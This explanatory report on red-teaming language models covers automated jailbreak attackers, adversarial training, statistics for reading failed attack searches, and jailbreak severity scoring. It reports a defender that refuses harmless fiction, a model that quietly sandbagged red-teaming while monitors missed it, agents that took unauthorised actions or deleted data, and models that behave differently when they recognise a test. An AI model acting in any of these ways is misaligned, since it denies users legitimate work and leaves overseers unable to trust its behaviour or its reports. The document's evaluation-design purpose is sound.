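Markasserithodi and colleagues tested whether other adversarial training could produce similar gains. They trained a second defender with the same starting model, procedure and settings, replacing only the attacker's rewrites with prompts collected from PAIR. Its average score fell by 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the first defender. The second defender resisted PAIR well but did much worse against AutoDAN, TAP and PAP.

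The comparison isolates the effect of the source of the training prompts. It probably understates the difference on unfamiliar attacks, because the second defender had trained against PAIR, one of the five attack methods in the test, and the first had not.

The researchers conclude more broadly that learning without templates reveals basic elements of attacks that narrower methods miss. A simpler explanation would be that any sufficiently varied collection of attacks works. They meant the second defender to rule this out, but its training prompts came from a single method, so they were not a varied collection. A better test would be to train a defender on a mixture of PAIR, TAP, persuasion and hand-written attacks. If it matched the 43.2%, variety would explain the result rather than the absence of templates.

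The experiment does not compare generated prompts with hand-written ones, although the researchers describe it as a comparison with "fixed attack templates". In PAIR, a language model writes and revises each prompt, so the wording is not fixed. To learn whether generated prompts make better training material than templates, someone would have to train a third defender on templates alone.

These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters and one training set-up. Language models scored every answer, and their errors could skew the comparison. For example, a judge that misreads fictional answers would affect the two defenders' scores differently if one of them refuses fiction more often. Repeating the whole cycle reportedly increased the reduction to 76.0% by the third round, with smaller gains each time.

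### A defender that refuses fiction

The training made the defender less likely to answer some harmless requests. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary prompts from Alpaca, but it answered only 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. The study of non-cooperative games, using its own judge, found that the same Llama model answered 84.4% of these safe prompts before any such training.

| Type of safe prompt | Answered |
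|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with two meanings | 44% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe contexts, such as games and fiction | 8% |

The defender seems to have learned to treat fiction as a warning sign. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the defender's strength comes from this same drawback, because most real jailbreaks use fictional frames. They accept that the model reacts to the frame and not to what the user wants. Such a model would be close to useless for a novelist or a game designer. More than a quarter of the hand-written role-play templates still got through.

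The choice of harmless examples may be part of the cause. The harmless prompts in the defender's training were ordinary Alpaca instructions, few of which look like attacks, so it could meet both training goals by answering plain requests and refusing stories. Its perfect result on new Alpaca prompts is therefore weak evidence against over-refusal, since they came from the same collection. Harmless stories and role-plays would have been more useful counterexamples, and testers can easily make them by putting a harmless request into a hand-written template where the harmful one would go.

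### Imitating hand-written attacks

Before attackers learned without examples, researchers had tried using people's attacks as a starting point. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models*, thought that human attacks were good but expensive and that machine-written ones were cheap but weak. Their method ran in a loop:

1. The researchers collected effective hand-written attacks and added an explanation of why each one worked.
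2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading chat model, read three of them with their explanations and wrote a new prompt in the same manner.
3. The target model answered, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the harm in the answer from 0 to 10.
4. If the rating was above 5, the new prompt joined the collection and could serve as an example in later rounds.

The researchers built sets of up to 1,600 prompts on eight subjects. They compared one set of 240 with 51 hand-written prompts and with 200 from an earlier automatically generated collection. These are the average harm ratings:

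| Target model | Hand-written | Earlier automatic | Imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.41 | 0.63 | 8.70 |
| text-davinci-003 | 6.35 | 1.87 | 7.18 |
| Alpaca-LoRA 7B | 6.63 | 4.12 | 8.80 |
| Alpaca-LoRA 13B | 6.33 | 3.44 | 8.72 |

The generated prompts scored higher on average than the hand-written prompts they imitated on every target, but the comparison favours them. The loop kept only prompts that had already drawn a high rating, so their average covers a selected group. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the prompts, rated the answers and served as one of the targets. The generated prompts' lead was widest on that model, at 3.29 points, and narrowest on text-davinci-003, at 0.83.

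Deng and colleagues used the same loop for defence. They trained a model to refuse the attacks, kept the attacks that still worked, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write more like them, and trained the model again. They focused on the attacks that still worked because they found that further training on those the model already resisted could lead to overfitting.

Imitating existing prompts is an efficient way to enlarge a small collection, and the results are easier to inspect than those of a trained attacker because each prompt is based on a known example. However, imitation is less likely to produce a new kind of attack. If all the originals are role-plays, most of the copies will be too, which limits how much the method can broaden a narrow collection.

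### Using the same prompts for every model

Templates seem fair because every model receives identical text. Generated prompts lack this advantage if the attacker adapts to each target, and simply replaying one target's prompts on the others can make the comparison worse. Suppose an attacker finds 100 prompts by working against model A and another 100 by working against model B, and the tester then sends all 200 to both models:

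| Where the prompts came from | Successes on A | Successes on B |
|---|---|---|
| Search against A | 60 | 25 |
| Search against B | 20 | 55 |

A tester with only the prompts from A would conclude that A was much weaker, and one with only the prompts from B would conclude that B was, even though each model fails 80 times across all 200 prompts. These numbers are invented, but Shelar and Desell's prompts also lost much of their effect on models other than the one they had evolved against.

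*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) turns generated attacks into a shared test. It runs existing attack methods against a small group of development models, pools the prompts, and selects a subset that works well across the group. Every model under test then receives this same fixed set. On 13 models that were not used to build it, the set drew harmful answers more effectively than earlier safety benchmarks did. When the test becomes too familiar, researchers can rerun the process to produce a new one with little human work.

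A frozen set of generated prompts has most of the practical advantages of templates, because anyone can read the prompts, rerun them and compare scores. It also shares templates' main weakness, which is that the prompts can't be adjusted after a refusal. If most of the development models used to select the prompts come from one company, the prompts may target the weaknesses of that company's models and make its rivals' models look stronger.

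Giving an adaptive attacker the same number of calls to each model is fair in a different sense, because the effort is equal even though the prompts differ. A fixed set shows which model better resists known attacks, while an equal budget shows which is harder to break. The two tests could rank the same models differently and both be correct.

### Automated attackers and people

People can also write new attacks and adapt to each refusal, as an attacker model does. OpenAI's GPT-Red beat human testers on prompt injection in scenarios from a competition. Anthropic has made the broadest comparison so far. Its automated system, Anvil, uses Claude models to look for weaknesses in the safeguards around other Claude models.

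Reports date the results differently because Anthropic published them in two parts. In February 2026, it set a goal of matching, by January 2027, the combined findings of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on October 6 and announced this on October 19. A fuller technical account followed on November 13, Beijing time, according to the Chinese news article *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (智东西, 2026).

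The October announcement covered classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the best results from Anvil and the bounty participants on the same eight challenges and three generations of classifier, 24 comparisons in all. Anvil found a more serious jailbreak in 23 and tied in the other, taking 24 to 48 hours. Participants in one bounty worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly serious jailbreak for one of the eight challenges and weaker ones for three more.

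The November account added two other areas:

| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Computer attacks: 24 combinations of task and model | Reported 11 successes in 22 attempted, of which 2 met Anthropic's definition | Succeeded in all 24 |
| Hidden reasoning: requests before the first substantial leak | About 102,200 | 435 |
| Hidden reasoning: total requests sent | About 2.04 million | About 132,000 |

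The result for computer attacks depends on what counts as a success. The experts reported eleven, but Anthropic discounted nine because the experts had used another model, with weak safeguards or none, to write or run part of the attack. Anthropic's rule is right for testing whether one protected model can be made to do the whole job. A real attacker could use both models, though, so the experts' count may be a better measure of the practical danger.

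Comparing the first leaks gives a ratio of 1 to 235, but luck affects any single discovery. By about 102,200 requests, when the experts had their first substantial leak, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks, a comparison that depends less on luck. Anvil's advantage here was speed and breadth, since the worst leaks each side found were about equally severe.

People tried more kinds of attack than Anvil, but Anvil usually carried them out better. Claude sorted samples of both sides' biological attacks into 54 strategies, of which 30 appeared on both sides, 18 only among the people's attacks and 6 only among Anvil's. The samples may have missed some strategies. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and the median score was 0.65 for the strategies only it used, compared with 0.38 for those only people used. A developer who dropped the human testers could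 still lose ideas that an automated attacker might later make effective.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) cautions that a fixed set of challenges can't establish that AI is better than safety experts overall. The people in the tests could also have had more help. A team of experts directing an attacker like Anvil would be a stronger opponent than either alone, and more like the well-funded groups that Anthropic says it wants to prepare for.

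Still, a long period without a successful human attack is less reassuring now that an automated attacker can find in two days what people miss in seven weeks. In February 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* cited a prototype's resistance to thousands of hours of human attacks as evidence of its strength. Anvil's results concern later classifiers and don't show that Anvil would have broken that prototype.

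### When an automated attacker holds back

An attacker model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target. Anvil succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model. In one test, Claude's own safeguards were switched on and blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Outsiders with access only to the protected version would therefore struggle to repeat Anthropic's results, whereas anyone can rerun a set of templates.

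*OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model underperformed on safety research such as red-teaming without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If such a model finds no jailbreak, the target may be safe or the attacker may not have tried. A tester can check by including targets with weaknesses the attacker should find, such as an older model that a known template still defeats.

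### Replayed attacks and new ones

Anthropic's work on hidden reasoning also offers an unusually direct comparison of fixed and adaptive tests, because it used both on successive versions of the same safeguard. It replayed recorded attacks, let Anvil attack afresh, and measured how often attempts in real traffic succeeded. 智东西 gives these figures:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
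| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The second and third rows count the requests it took for half of Anvil's sessions to produce a substantial leak. All the measures improved, but by very different amounts. The share of recorded attacks missed fell nearly eightyfold, which on its own would suggest that the problem was almost solved. Anvil could still get through, but it needed roughly three times as many requests. The improvement in real traffic was between these two, with attacks no longer succeeding on one model and succeeding at nearly half the old rate on the other. Anthropic made other improvements over the same period, so the new classifier doesn't account for the whole change in real traffic.

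A developer who relied only on the recorded attacks would have been much too confident. The recorded attacks were still useful for confirming that the old weaknesses had been fixed, and they are far quicker to run. As a compromise, Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before, and had Anvil continue from them. An evaluation then took three hours instead of about a day and still ranked the versions of the safeguard in the same order.

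### Which approach suits which purpose

| Purpose | Suitable approach | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a known weakness stays repaired | Hand-written templates or recorded attacks | A pass covers only attacks of that kind |
| Find out which frame causes a failure | A template beside the same request in plain words | Replies vary, so each needs several tries |
| Look for new weaknesses before release | An adaptive attacker model | The attacker may be weak, blocked or holding back |
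| Find new kinds of attack or harm | People, ideally with an automated attacker to develop their ideas | Most ideas may come from a few people |
| Compare models on known attacks | A frozen set of generated attacks from several development models | The set may favour models unlike those it came from |
| Compare how hard models are to break | An adaptive attacker with the same budget for each model | The ranking can change with the budget |
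| Enlarge a small collection of attacks | Imitation of hand-written examples | The copies inherit the gaps in the originals |
| Train a model to resist attacks | Varied generated attacks, with templates added | The model needs harmless stories and role-plays too |
| Estimate failures in ordinary use | Natural prompts from categories of real requests | Optimised attacks and templates both give the wrong rate |

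## What the results show about a model's safety

If a prompt gets the target model to write a cruel message to a colleague, that confirmed jailbreak proves the model has a weakness, no matter how many other prompts it refuses. A failed search shows only that this attacker did not find a weakness with this budget.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates the difference. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still thinks someone will probably find one eventually. Within days of the release, one report from researchers at Amazon was enough to show a narrower gap in the safeguards.

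This asymmetry concerns only whether a weakness exists. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a clean result can be the stronger evidence about how common the weakness is. Suppose a tester sends 520 prompts to find out whether a model fails on 1% or 0.5% of them. A result with no failures is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. Even exactly one failure is about seven times as likely from the safer model, because a model with a 1% failure rate would usually have failed more than once. This advantage disappears for rarer harms. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model.

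### Four claims about one result

Suppose a developer reports that an attacker made 3,000 attempts and none succeeded. Readers could take this as support for any of four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model resists these prompts | Enough independent attempts, and a judge with known error rates |
| It resists determined attackers | Several fresh searches by strong attackers that can adapt, including people, with proof that they succeed against weaker targets |
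| It is safe in ordinary use | Prompts that match real use, including innocent requests, long conversations and agents at work, and a check that the model does not behave differently in tests |
| It would cause little harm if someone broke its safeguards | A comparison of what the attacker gains with what is already available, and an estimate of how soon the developer would notice |

One claim about a model's safety can be true while another is false. A model might refuse all 3,000 prompts and then comply with the first new kind of attack. A small model might easily comply with harmful prompts but lack the knowledge to help anyone do serious damage.

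### What 3,000 failed attempts rule out

The rule that gave an upper bound of 1.5% for 200 party prompts comes from the chance that n independent attempts all fail, (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For 3,000 attempts, the bound is just under 0.1%. The tester can rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence because it would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. At the bound, a million similar requests could still produce about 1,000 failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies failure rates by the number of requests, but uses measured rates.

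| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Failures still possible in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero. But small tests often miss rare failures. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 73.1% chance of giving no harmful answers to StrongREJECT's 313 prompts.

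The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but prompts built from the same template or story tend to succeed or fail together. A common correction estimates the effective number of attempts as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is how strongly their results agree, from 0 to 1. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, 3,000 prompts count as roughly 880, and the bound rises to about 0.34%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the families for the final figure.

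A bound on the model's failure rate covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, unless the tester has evidence that real requests resemble them. Suppose all 3,000 test prompts are about office quarrels, and the model fails whenever a teenager asks for a cruel message to a classmate. The test would find no failures, even if many teenagers used the model.

Kaur compared two public lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real users. On one measure of similarity, the lists' prompts averaged 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real messages. This shows that the lists do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

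### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from a refused prompt by sending it many times, because a prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such small probabilities to predict how a model will behave when many more people use it.

They convert each prompt's probability p of drawing the harmful behaviour into a score:

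ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest prompts, the score that only one prompt in n exceeds tends to follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extended the line to larger numbers of prompts. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their tests of the single riskiest prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

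A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast gives a developer an estimate where an ordinary test would show only zero successes. The forecast assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt.

### When the attacker learns from its failures

An adaptive attacker violates the independence assumption because it chooses each new prompt based on the results of earlier ones. The chance of success changes as the attacker learns, so there is no single p to estimate. Many attempts can also fail for the same reason. If the attacker makes 3,000 attempts using versions of the leaving-party speech, and the target model has already learned to refuse it, those failures are little more evidence of safety than one failure would be.

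Kaur therefore counts the whole search as one trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial starts over with a different operator or random seed and no memory of the first.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, reports that by January 2026 one of Anthropic's defences had withstood 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak. The formula for independent attempts would put the success rate below about one in 66,000, but that figure would be meaningless if testers learned from their failures, as skilled testers do.

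The result also depended on the methods available at the time. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. This does not show that Anthropic's defence would have failed, since GPT-5.5 is a different company's system. But a failed search becomes weaker evidence of safety as attackers improve. Anvil's success where bug-bounty participants had failed also suggests this.

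A failed search can still be strong evidence if the tester knows how well the attacker distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. Let q₁ be the chance that a search succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. One failed search then favours the safer explanation by a factor of

(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

With Kaur's illustrative values of q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the factor is 9. A tester using a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to get the same factor if the possible failure rates were 0.1% and 0.05%. If q₀ were 0.85, the factor would be only 1.5, because the attacker would break most models, safe or not. A high attack success rate alone therefore does not make an attacker a good test of safety.

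Testers can estimate q₁ by running the whole search several times against a model with a known weakness. If that model is easier to break than the real target, the estimate will be too high. q₀ is even harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe enough.

### Harms that the exercise does not look for

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the answers may not describe practice inside large AI companies. Many of these collections are public, though, and can influence tests elsewhere.

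People who reused a collection usually kept its list of harms and rarely questioned it. One team chose mostly requests for illegal advice because it considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another built a test about social stigmas and kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. These decisions are defensible, but a reader who sees only the final success rate would not know about them.

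A red-blue exercise can magnify omissions in its seed prompts. If the seeds contain no request to spread a rumour about a colleague, the attacker may write thousands of prompts without testing that kind of request. More rounds of revision won't help, and joint training may leave the same gap in the attacker, defender and judge.

Culture and law also complicate the judge's work. One participant working abroad struggled to label prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from the law at home. Another noted that translating a test does not adapt it to another culture, since a phrase that sounds natural in English may sound odd in Korean. None of the 22 participants had worked on red-teaming with experts outside computer science, although some said judging certain harms required such expertise.

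Participants also rarely asked who might be harmed. They tested for a general population and did not consider how an answer might affect a child or an older person. Nineteen of the 22 participants tested only single requests, so they could not find harm that builds up over a conversation.

Some harmful answers follow innocent requests. One participant asked a model whether prolonged phone use would affect the user's eyesight. The English answer said it would inevitably ruin the user's vision and added a sarcastic remark about going blind now to avoid trouble later. The Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to continue. An attacker that starts from harmful requests is unlikely to find either answer, and a reviewer that checks prompts for harmful intent would reject the question.

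To find such failures, testers can send ordinary questions from real users and have the judge look only at the answers. They should include several languages and have people who know the culture review a sample. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend working with the groups most at risk to decide what counts as harm. Doing so would also improve the seeds.

Agents can misbehave without a harmful request. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of real coding sessions for another purpose. In some of these sessions, agents took unauthorised actions, went beyond their task or deleted data. A jailbreak test misses such cases because it measures whether the model obeys a harmful request, and here the requests were acceptable.

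To test for such misconduct, evaluators give the agent an ordinary task, leave it an opportunity to overstep, and record its actions as well as its final answer. Rare misconduct raises the same statistical problem as rare jailbreaks. Jones and colleagues included power-seeking actions in their forecasts, but the forecasts covered only kinds of behaviour they had chosen in advance.

### Models that recognise a test

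A test also loses value if the model can tell that it is a test and changes its behaviour. Li and colleagues studied whether models can recognise tests. They gave 12 models 413 conversations from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They measured success with AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

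The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified at least 90% of the StrongREJECT conversations as tests on every question the researchers used with it. This may be partly because blatantly harmful requests are rare in ordinary conversations. If so, a real attacker's request might also look like a test.

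Asking a model to identify tests shows what it can do when prompted, not whether it thinks about tests while answering. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. In every model, a pattern of activity separated test prompts from real ones better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test. If this pattern reflects recognition, searching the answers for remarks about being tested would miss most cases. The pattern could partly reflect other differences between the prompts, since the real ones were chat messages and the test ones came from question sets on mathematics, truthfulness and honesty.

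The same study mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that Llama 3.3 70B also distinguishes tests from real use internally, and that it represents current safety tests as tests.

The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is more mixed:

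- *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic turned down internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.
- *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when they recognise a test, perhaps because nothing real seems to be at stake.
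- In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the effect depended on what Qwen3-32B thought the test was for. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its abilities than when it treated it as a test of its boundaries.
- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap, a difference in behaviour linked to whether a model thinks it is being observed, of more than 1%.

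A tester therefore cannot apply a standard correction, because recognition may make one model look too safe, make another look too dangerous and leave a third unchanged. The experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most worrying of these results, because it turned down the internal features directly and behaviour got worse. But that change may have affected more than recognition.

More realistic prompts should help, but surface detail may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that whether a model recognized a test depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the scenario looked. For the insulting message, adding a company name and an office address may matter less than giving the user a believable reason to ask. A tester can also place the same request in a real conversation and in a generated prompt, then compare how often the model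 complies. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a recognition score beside each safety result, which would show readers which results to treat with caution.

### Why counting successes does not measure danger

An attack success rate gives every success the same weight, so an insult that anyone could have written counts as much as code that lets a novice break into a hospital's computers. A model with ten trivial failures will look worse than one with a single disastrous failure.

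The US government's response to the Fable 5 jailbreak shows why this matters. The Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 12, three days after the release, the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

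Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, and CNAS, writing before the controls ended, described its severity as contested. Anthropic and CNAS both wanted an agreed way to settle such disputes.

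Anthropic then published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with computer attacks. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four points:

| Point | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? |
| Breadth | On how many kinds of target or attack does it work? |
| Ease of weaponization | How little skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? |
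| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? |

The total score determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the scores understate the danger, but not lower it. Under the scoring rules, a jailbreak with no capability gain stays at 0, whatever its other features.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, on the draft's assumption that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be at level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The danger is different even though the model's answer and the attack success rate are the same in both cases.

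Because the scale adds the four scores together, a jailbreak with a small capability gain could still reach a fairly high level if it is broad, easy to use and well known. Reviewers should therefore publish all four scores with the level. The scale is also unsuitable for harms outside computer security, such as an insulting message that hurts a colleague but gives its sender no new capability.

CNAS proposes four similar points. One of them, which Anthropic's draft does not score separately, is whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. An attacker that gets one harmful reply in a red-blue exercise has not shown that it could keep the model working on a harmful project for hours.

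Even a severe jailbreak may do limited damage if the developer notices it quickly. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. A claim that a jailbroken model would cause little harm should be supported by evidence of how long the developer takes to detect a jailbreak, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

### Comparing versions of a model

Defenders of automated testing can reply that developers don't need to know the true rate of harm to compare versions of a model. If the same attackers test every version with the same budget and judge, many measurement errors will affect all versions similarly. A rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 6% after an update would then be a useful warning, even if neither figure predicts what real users will experience.

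This is a good argument for running the tests often. Frequent testing works best when failures are fairly common, because detecting small differences between low failure rates requires large tests. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 400 prompts in HarmBench, the chance is only 18.7%. These figures assume a separate sample of prompts for each version. Sending both versions the same prompts and looking at those where the results differ can reduce the number needed.

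The errors also have to stay the same from one version to the next. As in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge may make different errors on each version, and the developer may have trained the new version on the test prompts. Test recognition is a particular concern because models seem to get better at it with each generation. If a newer model refuses more often partly because it recognises the test better, the attack success rate will fall without a matching gain in safety in real use.

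Testers should therefore measure recognition in both versions, in addition to using human checks and fresh searches. These checks matter more when the new version appears safer than when it appears less safe. If the new version repeatedly gives a harmful answer that the old one reliably refused to give, the developer can read the answer, confirm the failure and start fixing it.
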